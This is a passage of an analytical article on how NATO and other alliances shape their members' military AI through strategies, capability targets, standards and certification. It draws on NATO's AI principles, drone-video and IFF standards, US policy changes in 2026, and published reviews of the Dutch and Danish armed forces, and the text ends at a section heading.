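# Strategic planning versus standards and certification in the governance of military AI by alliances

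## How an alliance can influence what its members build

A military alliance is a group of states that promise to help defend one another but keep their own armed forces. Those forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that normally takes human intelligence, such as picking out objects in photographs or steering a drone that has lost its radio link. How one member builds and uses AI affects the others, since their forces fight side by side and act on one another's information. But an alliance cannot order a member to build, buy or give up a military AI system.

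Members can plan together, which means agreeing on common aims and on which forces each should provide. They can also write technical standards and have somebody certify the products, units or people that meet them. Most of the experience with these methods comes from NATO, the alliance of European and North American states founded in 1949. Similar limits apply in AUKUS, a security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and in the European Union, whose member states also control their own armies.

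### Why the influence is indirect

According to NATO, members of every committee, from the top council down, consult until they reach a decision that all of them can accept, rather than vote. A government that dislikes a draft rule on military AI can therefore block it, or hold out for vaguer wording, long before the rule applies to its own forces. Defence planning has a small exception. A member cannot on its own veto the targets that the others want to give it, though it still decides what to do about them.

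NATO also owns few systems collectively, and it describes them as a "small fraction" of what members bring. They include five surveillance drones, the AWACS radar aircraft and some fuel pipelines. NATO can choose the software for its drones, but members own, buy and operate the vast majority of the other systems and choose the software for those.

NATO also gains little leverage over members with large economies by withholding common funding. NATO (2026) capped that funding for 2027 at EUR 6.5 billion, which has to cover the civil budget, the military budget and shared investment. Members have separately pledged to spend 5% of their GDP a year on defence and related security, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology*. A state with an economy of EUR 1 trillion that kept this pledge would spend EUR 50 billion a year, more than seven times the entire common fund, so it would not need alliance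 money to buy an AI tool.

### One purchase, seen through each instrument

Suppose an alliance member wants to buy an AI tool that flags anything that looks like a vehicle in its surveillance drone footage, so that analysts do not have to watch every hour of it. Such a tool would be ordinary. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine's Defence Ministry has described systems that analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets.

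Planning instruments affect this purchase only indirectly. In a strategy, members agree on aims and principles without giving any one of them a task. In its AI strategies of 2021 and 2024, NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The buyer, like every other member, has endorsed these principles, so it ought to choose a tool that works reliably and make somebody answerable for the results. However, the strategies don't set an acceptable error rate or provide for inspecting members.

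Each round of the NATO Defence Planning Process (NDPP), the four-year cycle that sets targets for members and reviews how they meet them, begins with political guidance. In this guidance, the allies decide how many operations they want to be able to run, and of what size and kind. These decisions are several levels more general than a decision about a single video tool.

NATO can influence what its members build through capability targets, which assign a force or capability to a particular member with a priority and a timeline. NATO defines the effect it wants and leaves the means to the member. In NATO's own example, an ally may agree to provide a clear picture of what is happening on the ground in an operational area. The member could meet that target with an AI tool, but it could also hire more analysts or buy satellite images. A target in this form therefore cannot by itself bring AI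 into a member's forces or keep a bad AI tool out of them. Future targets may address AI more directly, since NATO's 2024 AI strategy lists among its desired outcomes "measurable steps" to integrate AI through commitments in the planning process.

Standards deal with the product directly. NATO's *Standardization* defines a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". In a NATO standardization agreement, or STANAG, members agree to implement a standard in whole or in part, with or without reservations. NATO has hundreds of STANAGs, on matters from ammunition sizes to refuelling in the air. STANAG 4609, the one for drone video, covers how to encode the video, attach the accompanying data and keep the two in step, according to ImpleoTV's *STANAG 4609 ISR video* (2025), a software vendor's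 guide. The buyer would want its drones and its new tool to use this format so that a neighbouring army's headquarters can open the footage. The aim is interoperability, the ability of forces and systems from different members to work together.

Someone then has to test whether products meet the standard, which is called conformity testing. For drone video, the Motion Imagery Standards Board, a US government body that develops these standards for the United States and NATO, maintains software that examines a video file and its attached data. Its programme also provides for test reports and certificates of conformance. The international standards organisation, ISO, defines certification in *Conformity assessment* as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Armed forces use the term more loosely, for a formal finding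 by any authorised body, and they also certify units and people. A certificate is most useful when other members accept it without repeating the tests, which is called mutual recognition.

The tool could meet all these requirements and still mistake haystacks for vehicles, because using the right video format doesn't make it better at finding vehicles. To certify that it can find them, an authorised body would need a performance standard. The standard might require the tool to find 90 of every 100 vehicles in a fixed set of test footage, with a limit on false alarms. The body would also need people to run the tests, which armed forces call testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NATO has little of this for AI so far. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB), which the allies set up in 2022 to put the six principles into practice, began work on a certification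 standard for responsible AI in February 2023.

Strategic planning overlaps in places with standards and certification. NATO's Alliance Digital Strategy (2026) only "advised and strongly encouraged" members to align their own digital work with its principles, but it made alignment mandatory for any state that joins the shared networks of a NATO-led operation. A planning document can therefore work somewhat like a technical requirement when members must follow it to join something they want to join.

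### What is different about AI

Older military standards mostly concern things whose behaviour follows from their design. A cartridge with the right dimensions and pressure will fit the rifle. An AI tool of the kind in the example learns its behaviour from data. To teach it to recognise a missile site, developers show it many images of known sites instead of writing a rule for what one looks like. Two members could buy tools that use the same video format and get different answers from the same footage, because the developers trained them on different pictures. Testers cannot predict these answers from the specification, so they have to run the tool on footage, and the result holds only for conditions that resemble the test. A tool that does well over dry farmland in summer may do badly in snow.

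The tool also keeps changing. The UK government estimated in June 2025 that drone technology in Ukraine evolves every six weeks on average. Each retraining can alter which mistakes the software makes, so a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. The Motion Imagery Standards Board already ties every conformity assessment to one version of its standard, because the standard itself changes. A learned tool changes too, and faster than the board can update its standards. The board nominally meets three times a year, and its draft standards then go through a 45-day review. NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025 allows up to 24 months to bring a new technology into service, about 17 of those six-week cycles.

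Sharing data is probably the harder problem for an alliance. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg notes that states ordinarily share finished intelligence reports and leave out technical detail about the source. Training an AI system takes far more material, and it has to be raw. Raw images and intercepts can reveal exactly what a state's sensors can and cannot do. States also fear that a partner will use the material for its own ends. Lin-Greenberg's example is Turkey, which may have used intelligence from the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. There are technical obstacles too. Even within the US armed forces, reconnaissance video is stored on separate networks in different formats, and contractors treat much sensor data as their own property.

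Lin-Greenberg argued that military AI affects both the operations and the decisions of alliances. Some members will have the technology and others will not, so those that have it may end up doing most of the work and resenting it, much as a few allies carried the 1999 air war over Kosovo because the rest had few precision weapons. AI also shortens the time available for choosing a response, while allies need more time than a single state because they must consult one another. They may also trust the software to different degrees. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 43% of respondents in Turkey trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 21% in Canada.

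Lin-Greenberg bases the argument on alliance theory and analogies with earlier technology, and presents it as a framework for later testing. The survey figures describe the general public, whose trust in AI may have little to do with what a commander will accept. The point about data is stronger, since it follows from what the software needs and how states already treat intelligence. Lin-Greenberg's proposed remedies rely mostly on standards, with common data formats and labels written into STANAGs, along with formal agreements on who shares what. Another proposal is secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other.

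Events in 2026 offer limited evidence of how an alliance can influence what its members build. In March Ukraine, a NATO partner but not a member, opened its battlefield data to allies who want to train AI models. In August Britain made an agreement for access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform with more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that British firms work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset, and that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay. A state can therefore let partners train on its footage without handing it over, and without an alliance standard. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) with Ukraine does not create legal obligations.

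However, Ukraine is unusually willing to share its data. It wants to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of a full-scale war, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. It is also the sole owner of that data, which comes mainly from one battle-management system. An alliance lacks both advantages when each member holds its own footage, in its own format and under its own secrecy rules. In the Alliance Digital Strategy, NATO wants members to label data consistently and share it across linked national stores, "whilst preserving national data sovereignty".

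### Standards that pay and standards that cost

The video format in STANAG 4609 is a coordination standard, meaning that each member gains from following it once the others do. Such a standard needs little policing, because if the other members all use the format, a buyer that picks a different one mostly hurts itself by producing footage that the others can't open.

If NATO wrote a standard for testing the vehicle-finding tool, the buyer would have to measure false alarms in bad weather and on footage of farm traffic and refugee columns, and repeat the tests after every update. The tests would cost money and delay the tool, while much of the benefit would go to civilians whom the software might mistake for a convoy and to allied gunners who act on its flags. This is a restraint standard, which burdens the member that follows it and mainly benefits others. If the other members skip the tests,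 the careful one has a slower programme and is no safer from their mistakes. Consensus also makes such a standard harder to write, because the most reluctant government can keep its requirements weak.

Many standards partly serve a member's own interests and partly burden it. A buyer has its own reason to do some of the testing, because it does not want to waste shells on tractors mistaken for military vehicles. Common labels for training images help members coordinate, but sharing the labelled footage burdens the member that provides it, for the reasons Lin-Greenberg set out. A member could therefore adopt the labels faithfully and still share no footage.

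### How to tell whether an instrument worked

A signed document is easy to mistake for a changed army. Four questions, taken in order, help to keep them apart:

1. Did the members agree the document? Every published NATO strategy has passed this step, because nothing gets through without consensus. It is weak evidence of anything further.
2. Did the members adopt it nationally? For a STANAG this means ratification, a member's formal answer to the agreement, which NATO records in a database. For a strategy it would mean a national policy or purchasing rule that carries the principles over.
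3. Did their forces change? Implementation is the actual use of a standard in a member's units, and a government can ratify without it. In the example, one would look at whether a drone unit in the field sends video that an ally can open, and whether anyone tested the tool before the unit relied on it.
4. Would they have changed anyway?

Official reporting is least likely to answer the fourth question. A member that buys the video tool in 2026 has many reasons to do so that are unrelated to NATO, starting with Ukraine's results. Crediting the purchase to a capability target would require evidence that the member changed its plans after receiving the target, or a comparison with similar states that received none. Few measurements of this kind exist for AI, so part of the evidence has to come from older cases such as ammunition and the airworthiness of drones.

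NATO's own indicators mostly stop at the third step. For the Alliance Digital Strategy, NATO plans to track, among other things, the share of its missions that use cloud services, the gains in operational effectiveness "attributed to AI adoption", and how many staff obtain certificates. Such a gain in effectiveness would be good evidence that AI helped a mission, but it would not show whether the strategy had led any member to adopt the AI.

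## NATO's AI strategies of 2021 and 2024

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. Its four aims are to encourage responsible use of AI, speed up its adoption in forms that work across the alliance, protect members' own AI technology, and guard against hostile uses. The strategy centres on six Principles of Responsible Use. In the public summary, NATO and its members promise to apply these principles to every AI system they build or consider fielding, throughout its life. NATO calls the principles a baseline, notes that some members already had their own, and adds that the new ones do not "affect or supersede" any existing obligation.

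### What the principles ask of a real system

Each principle is only a few lines long. Suppose the buyer of the vehicle-finding tool for drone footage took its commitment seriously. It would have to do roughly this:

- Lawfulness. Members are to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights law, "as applicable". Military lawyers would have to look at how the tool fits into targeting, for instance whether artillery may fire on a flag that no analyst has checked.
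- Responsibility and accountability. Members must apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and keep a human clearly responsible. The buyer would name the officer who accepts the tool into service and the one who answers for a strike that relies on it.
- Explainability and traceability. An application has to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The buyer would keep a record of the footage behind each version, and analysts would get some indication of why the software flagged an object. Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, sketch a case from a submarine's periscope, in which the software cannot settle whether a fishing boat is civilian or military. A heat map of the image reveals that it had wrongly taken the boat's harpoon as a military feature.
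- Reliability. Each application needs "explicit, well-defined use cases", and members must test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. The buyer would write down which sensors, terrain and weather the tool is for, test it there, and test it again after each retraining.
- Governability. People must be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Somebody would therefore have to go on comparing the tool's flags with what was really on the ground, and the unit would have to be able to work without it.
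- Bias mitigation. Members are to take "proactive steps" against unintended bias in data, development and use. NATO has in mind traits such as gender and ethnicity. A vehicle finder could develop a related fault if its training footage mostly showed pickup trucks driven by fighters, and it then flagged the farmers of a whole region.

Reliability is fairly easy to measure. The other five principles leave more to judgement, and in three of the six NATO qualified the central demand with "appropriate" or "appropriately". The two principles that mention outside checks, explainability and reliability, allow them at NATO level, national level or both. A member may therefore test and certify its own tools by its own procedures. One ally could buy a tool after a year of trials and another could buy it after a short demonstration, and both could say that they had kept their commitment.

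### The revision of 2024

Allied leaders issued a revised strategy in Washington in July 2024. They kept the six principles unchanged. Most of the new urgency concerned generative AI, which produces text, code and images. The allies now thought it "vital" to use this technology, where applicable, "as soon as possible". They also raised the number of desired outcomes from six to nine, two of which pair planning with standards.

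The planning outcome, the call for measurable steps through the NDPP, concerns how much AI members field. The standards outcome concerns how carefully they field it and is, in NATO's wording, "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools for adopting AI responsibly. NATO could meet the literal wording by publishing more documents. The public summary doesn't link the two outcomes. NATO could have written that an AI system counts towards a planning commitment only after it has passed an agreed assessment. As the text stands, a member could buy the vehicle-finding tool and report a measurable step without using an assessment template. Neither outcome includes a number, a deadline or the name of a member.

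The 2024 strategy's summary uses firmer language on testing than the 2021 one. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that national test centres, which in 2021 "could" support NATO's work on AI, are now part of an alliance-wide testing system that "will" use them. These centres belong to the network of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups whose technology has military uses. The allies also wrote that their test facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an application is safe to use and follows the principles.

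The reliability principle in NATO's 2021 strategy relied on "established" certification procedures. In its 2024 strategy, however, NATO admitted that it still needed a better understanding of which skilled testers, safety bodies and certification functions were available to carry them out. It promised to recommend best practices once it had that understanding.

### Who checks

A strategy binds members politically but not legally. Ministers endorse it, but parliaments do not ratify it and no court can hear a complaint about it. Members also do not send NATO a formal national response, whereas they do for a STANAG. The published summaries set out no reporting duty, inspections or penalties. The full texts, which are not public, may be more demanding.

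Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2021 that the principles in NATO's first AI strategy resembled the American ones but came with a plan to verify that members followed them. The allies have since set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB), but its planned certificate would cover individual systems and give the board no power over a member that never applies for one.

For *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, Herzog and Kunertova (2024) read the alliance's main documents on new technology and interviewed senior officials in Brussels in March 2023. Both were scholars at ETH Zurich, and one had worked at NATO headquarters. Their notes cite seven officials, all anonymous. They identified five obstacles to putting NATO's plans into practice, the last being that national authorities are responsible for compliance with its codes and certificates. NATO, they wrote, has "neither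 the capacity nor mandate" to monitor what members adopt or to enforce its standards. In their view, the success of its AI policy depends entirely on what national governments do.

The study drew on a small sample of seven people at headquarters and did not include a survey of defence ministries, so it does not show how many members changed their rules after 2021. The point about mandate hardly depends on the interviews, since it follows from NATO's structure, but the point about capacity depends more on what officials said in early 2023. They described a shortage of technical experts so serious that NATO pulled key people out of other work, and about a quarter of its personnel became involved in setting up and carrying out the wider strategy on emerging technology. The shortage may have eased since.

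Herzog and Kunertova saw one possible incentive for governments and firms to comply, the hope of winning NATO's support for their own innovation projects. But DIANA had a budget of only EUR 50 million, while DARPA, the American agency officials compare it to, had more than USD 4 billion.

### Whether members took the principles up

Uptake of the six principles should show in national policies written after 2021 that cite or copy them, but it is hard to trace because the principles were themselves partly a copy. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO turned "equitable" into bias mitigation, widened "responsible" and "traceable", and added lawfulness. Both lists include the ability to "disengage" or "deactivate" a system that misbehaves. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon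 official, said in a U.S. Air Force news report that the close similarity between the lists was no accident and reflected common values as well as American leadership.

France also took a position before NATO did, in 2019, when its armed forces ministry committed itself to respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of commanders. Britain published five principles of its own in June 2022, eight months after the NATO strategy. They include responsibility, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm, and overlap heavily with NATO's six. The United States also kept working from its own principles. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes a 2022 Defense Department plan with 64 lines of effort, all organised around the department's own principles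 and tenets.

According to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*, a white paper from Brussels on trustworthy AI for defence refers to NATO's six principles. NATO itself has reused them as a "common baseline" in its text on autonomous systems. These are signs that the vocabulary has spread among institutions. A national purchasing rule that adopted the principles would be much stronger evidence of NATO's influence. For the largest military AI programme in the alliance, the influence ran the other way, from Washington to NATO.

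The people who work on these policies seem to see the same gap. At a one-day workshop in 2025, summarised by Bekkers, Bumpers and Tucker, one group agreed that allies name similar technologies in their policy documents and want similar things from them, but thought the difficulty was putting shared objectives into practice in very different national settings. Participants contrasted the European Union, which has legislative and budgetary powers, with NATO, which has "standards and soft coordination". Most of the discussion was off the record, so it is impossible to tell which governments, if any, supported these views.

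### The United States changes its policy

American policy in 2025 and 2026 is a difficult test for NATO's strategy, because the United States supplied most of the strategy's principles and has been rewriting its own. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "secure and reliable" systems, but the German Marshall Fund notes that the plan defined neither word.

The sharper break came on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy in a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo lists test, evaluation and certification rules among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also calls for commercial models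 to reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

Hegseth also redefined "Responsible AI" in the memo to mean that the models the department buys must be free of ideological "tuning" and of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services were to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, and the department's AI office was to bring all existing guidance into line.

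Of NATO's six principles, lawfulness is the one Hegseth's memo most clearly keeps. Reliability is harder to ensure, since 30 days leaves little time to test a new model for each use, although NATO never set a minimum testing period. The concern about bias has almost reversed, because NATO's ministers worried about software that disadvantages people by ethnicity or gender, whereas the memo lists diversity, equity and inclusion among the things to keep out.

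The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, is closer to the older language. It requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to NATO's principle of governability. President Trump kept commanders accountable, ordered standard TEVV methods within 120 days, and gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. None of the policy's four pillars corresponds to explainability. The interoperability the memorandum calls for is between American agencies.

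Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, assessed the memorandum favourably in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* and interpreted it as requiring both speed and safeguards. Nguyen also described a change that matters more to allies. The Biden administration had sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing and pressed for shared international norms, while the new approach brings testing inside the government and writes assurance into contracts. Allies have no obvious place in this system, though they could benefit if Washington shared the results.

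A revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 and reviewed by Bloomberg, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. It would be difficult to show that the doctrine breaks NATO's principles, because they call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and clear human responsibility, and a government could argue that monitoring provides both.

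KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten AI projects, out of 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. But four officials answered that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that supports this work had filled three of its ten posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, attributed the tenets' weak influence to their form, saying "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day".

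Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. Still, the result is relevant to NATO's strategy, because compliance was uneven even though the Pentagon had an office to help the teams and could give them all orders, which NATO cannot do.

The alliance does not appear to have responded in public to either American document. A joint statement would have needed Washington's agreement, because NATO decides by consensus. The published strategies also contain no procedure for one ally to question another's compliance. Binding limits on American military AI are more likely to come from Congress than from NATO. In June 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft defence bill would have barred the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and required reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous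 weapons.

### Voluntary declarations outside NATO

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is also voluntary, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, more than belong to NATO. Like NATO's principles, it asks governments to test military AI within well-defined uses and to be able to deactivate it. Sasha Baker, the US under secretary of defense for policy, defended it on a U.S. Air Force page as a way to advance international norms and build a community where states can exchange best practices.

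The other is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

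Each state decides for itself whether to sign, so the American change of position was visible within a day. Such a change does not show in NATO's strategy, because all the allies agreed to it together and none has to renew its endorsement. The United States therefore still counts as committed to the six principles.

### What strategies are good for

Supporters of NATO's principles expect them to influence companies as well as governments. In October 2022 several robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to weaponise their products, and Herzog and Kunertova report that the pledge made NATO officials think harder about their reputation in the private sector. A software firm can use published principles to judge what kind of customer NATO would be.

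There is some evidence that the message reaches industry. Anneken and colleagues, who work for the German defence firm HENSOLDT and the Fraunhofer research organisation, reviewed the American, NATO and British-linked principles before drawing up their own. But they described NATO's only briefly, as relatively similar to the American ones, and drew their principle of traceability from the American and British-linked principles. HENSOLDT also already sells to armed forces. A civilian software company that took on defence work because of the principles would be stronger evidence, but nobody has documented one.

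The second benefit that supporters describe is a common vocabulary, which makes talks easier. Drafting it also educated governments that had no AI specialists. Herzog and Kunertova found that the discussions around NATO's 2021 technology strategy worked as on-the-job training, especially for small delegations. But the vocabulary helps only while members mean the same thing by it. Since January 2026, an American official and a Dutch one could both promise "responsible AI" and have quite different purchases in mind. The Dutch official could at least still cite the six written principles, which the United States endorsed.

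The third argument is that principles lay the groundwork for rules. NATO presented its principles in 2021 as a foundation for more detailed practices, and its text on autonomous systems and its work on a certificate both build on them. Negotiators who would have fought for years over a binding test standard could agree on "reliability" quickly and leave the numerical thresholds for later. However, they may never agree on those thresholds, which also require consensus.

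Herzog and Kunertova add two criticisms. Publishing principles may put NATO at a military disadvantage, because Russia and China are unlikely to accept similar limits. And if some members ignore the principles, NATO as a whole loses credibility. These criticisms are in some tension, since a principle can disadvantage an army only if it changes what the army does. The American case supports the second, because the United States rewrote its own guidance in January 2026 without having to ask its allies or explain itself to them.

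## Capability targets in NATO's defence planning

NATO's capability targets give each member its own tasks, which NATO's AI strategies did not. Most of the targets are secret, but Denmark and the Netherlands have published summaries of how well they met theirs.

### How a target comes about

NATO's defence planning runs in four-year cycles of five steps each. The Dutch defence minister gave parliament the dates of the latest cycle in *Financiële en personele doorrekening van de NAVO-capaciteitsdoelstellingen 2025* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025).

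1. Political guidance. In the latest round, the allies settled their level of ambition, meaning the operations they want to be able to run, in 2023. The Czech defence researcher Petras (2026), in *Capability Challenges of NATO Multi-Domain Operations*, gives the ambition as one very large joint operation, or two major ones and six smaller ones.
2. Requirements. NATO has two strategic commands, one for running operations and one for preparing future forces. Together they work out what the planned operations would take and put it in a single list for the whole alliance, the Minimum Capability Requirements. They issued the latest list in March 2024.
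3. Apportionment. The commands divide the list into a package for each ally, following the principles of fair burden-sharing and "reasonable challenge". NATO proposed the packages in July 2024, discussed them with each government, and held a last joint session in mid-April 2025. Defence ministers adopted them that June.
4. Implementation. Members buy equipment, recruit and train, and NATO helps by setting up multinational projects for the worst shortages. This work continues throughout the cycle.
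5. Review. Every two years, each member fills in a survey of its forces, plans and budget. NATO staff then write a detailed analysis of each member, including what its plans mean for the alliance's top commander in Europe, and a shorter overview. Ministers normally endorse the results in June of even years.

In *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*, Lapsley and Vandier (2025) write that the latest planning round was closer to actual war plans than earlier ones. They are describing their own work, since Angus Lapsley is NATO's assistant secretary general for defence policy and planning and Admiral Pierre Vandier heads the command that prepares future forces. For thirty years, they write, planners asked for heavy forces to defend NATO territory while operations abroad called for light ones. Planners now start from the plans for defending particular regions, and may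 ask an ally for an army corps with a role in one of those plans.

In the third and fifth steps, NATO decides by "consensus minus one". If the other 31 allies agree that the Netherlands should provide another infantry battalion, the Dutch government cannot block the decision. Without this rule, each member could strike the most expensive items off its own list. But any other ally can block a target, so a member can still avoid one if it persuades a single ally to object. The ministers who adopt the packages promise only to include the targets in their national planning.

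In practice, NATO still seems to seek the consent of the member concerned. In March 2025, Defense News quoted Vandier as saying that 80% of the allies had accepted the proposed targets. He said the biggest members had agreed, "even those who didn't usually accept".

### A target with a standard attached: IFF Mode 5

Most targets describe forces, but NATO has also made a planning requirement of equipment with its own technical standard, identification friend or foe (IFF), which identifies friendly aircraft and ships. A radar or missile launcher sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. The code changed once a day under the older version, Mode 4, but changes every few seconds under its successor, Mode 5, according to Aviation Today (2019), so the reply is harder to fake.

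The United States started the change from Mode 4 to Mode 5 when its Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a new signal in 1995, and NATO's members ratified the matching agreement, STANAG 4193, in 2002, according to Armada International's *À La Mode*. *Monitoring STANAG Implementation* (Myriounis, 2018), a presentation by a Greek naval officer, listed Mode 5 as a major capability requirement of 2017 and paired it with STANAG 4193 as an example of making standards an integral part of defence planning. NATO, the US Joint Chiefs and the National Security Agency, which is responsible for American codes, required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020.

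Armada International put the cost of converting one combat aircraft at $274,000 to $487,000, so a member with 60 older fighters would have paid roughly $16 million to $29 million, not counting its radars and ships. NATO also wanted independent proof that the new equipment worked. The Italian Ministry of Defence (2025) quotes a NATO policy under which each country names a certification authority and at least one test organisation that is independent of the applicant. The testers use NATO's tests to check both the device and the complete aircraft or ship against STANAG 4193.

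NATO does not appear to have published how many members met the deadline, but several started late or were still converting long after it. Bulgaria began work only in January 2020, on 16 air defence radars, six ships, six helicopters and two transport aircraft, according to the NCI Agency's *Agency kicks off work on Bulgarian NATO Combat Identification System upgrades*. Italy signed a $90 million contract for army and navy radars in March 2020, less than four months before the deadline.

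A year after the deadline, the manufacturer HENSOLDT stated that all NATO countries were still converting (ASDNews, *Hensoldt Modernises German Air Force Identification Systems*, 2021). Because this was a sales announcement, it is weak evidence about the alliance as a whole but better evidence about HENSOLDT's own customers. In November 2021 the company still had contracts to upgrade German, French and British equipment (ASDNews, 2021).

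Public documents do not show whether the review covered Mode 5. NATO completed its overviews of Denmark and the Netherlands in October 2020, less than four months after the deadline, and neither mentions Mode 5. The detailed staff analyses may mention it, but they are not public.

Members had a strong reason to convert to Mode 5 apart from NATO's planning. Defence24's *Polish IFF Systems in Use* linked the date to the American decision to end Mode 4. Britain's defence ministry spent £260 million on Mode 5, and its procurement agency, DE&S, warned in *New system reduces the risk of friendly fire* that without it the country "would be unable to deploy on coalition operations overseas". A member that ignored the requirement would have had aircraft that its allies could not recognise. Mode 5 is therefore a coordination standard, and the planning requirement probably added little to the pressure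 beyond a place in national budgets. Members had ratified the standard 15 years before NATO listed it as a major requirement. A rule about testing the vehicle-finding tool would lack this pressure, because allies can still open the footage if the buyer skips the tests.

### What the published reviews show

The Netherlands has published the most about its own targets. After a parliamentary motion, its government began to release an unclassified overview of the Dutch chapter of each review. NATO provides this overview on request, according to a 2024 ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Readers can follow the same targets over almost four years by comparing the overviews for two review rounds, NATO (2020) and NATO (2024).

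| What NATO asked for | October 2020 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Three infantry battalions in the heavy brigade | One missing | One missing |
| Four infantry battalions in the medium brigade | Two missing | Two missing |
| A Dutch-owned tank battalion | None | None; NATO recommends buying tanks |
| 52 F-35 fighters | 46 planned | Planned number still too low |
| Reconnaissance capabilities due in the short term | Drones expected three years early | Met three years early |
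| Signal-collection platforms from 2028 | No funded plans | Two of five in current plans |
| Share of GDP spent on defence | 1.36% (2019 estimate) | 2.05% (2024 projection) |

The Dutch spent far more in 2024 than in 2019, but the three missing battalions still did not exist and NATO found no plans to create them. NATO had recorded a shortage of battalions in both brigades as early as its 2017/18 review. In the same years, the air force met its early reconnaissance targets ahead of time, delivering drones three years early. The government probably wanted the drones anyway, whereas the battalions would have taken money and soldiers that it preferred to use elsewhere. In 2020, NATO noted that the great majority of Dutch capital spending was going to the navy and air force. The targets seem to have had the least effect where they conflicted with national preferences.

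In a June 2024 review, NATO recommended that the Netherlands buy its own tanks and more F-35s. In September, the Dutch government published a defence plan that funded both a tank battalion and additional fighters. The timing suggests that the review had some influence. However, NATO had pointed out the missing tanks in 2020 without result, and the war in Ukraine, which by 2024 had lasted two years, may also explain the change.

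NATO (2020), the published review of Denmark from the same round, is blunter. Ministers had given Denmark three priorities: a heavy infantry brigade, reconnaissance and intelligence, and anti-submarine warfare. NATO found a worrying lack of progress on all three. An improved sonar for Danish ships was six years behind schedule. For some other targets, including three air-to-air refuelling aircraft, Denmark had "no plans and no intent" to provide everything NATO had asked for. The reviewers concluded that Danish and NATO planning priorities were misaligned. Denmark could not veto these targets, but nothing prevented it from leaving them unmet.

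The reviewers warned both countries that other allies might have to provide part of the two countries' fair share. A member that falls behind can also face public criticism. Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, criticised Belgium before its own parliament after the country spent 1.1% of GDP on defence in 2023, according to Belga News Agency's *NATO official criticises Belgium for failing to meet own targets*. The process does not include fines or loss of rights.

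Publication makes the criticism more useful to members of parliament who want to press their government. In Belgium, the opposition politician Theo Francken cited the Dutch example when he proposed a resolution to publish the Belgian chapter (Francken 2024, *Proposition de résolution relative à la publication du chapitre belge*). The resolution also asked the government to treat NATO's targets as an important reference point when drawing up the budget and to explain any departure from them. A committee approved an amended version by 13 votes to none, with one abstention (Van den Heuvel and Weydts 2025, *Proposition de résolution relative à la publication du chapitre belge*). By then Francken was defence minister and so belonged to the government that the resolution addressed.

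Two countries are a small sample, and governments that let the public read NATO's criticism may take it more seriously than others do. The overviews also show what a member lacks at a given moment but include no comparison with a similar state that received no targets.

### The spending pledges

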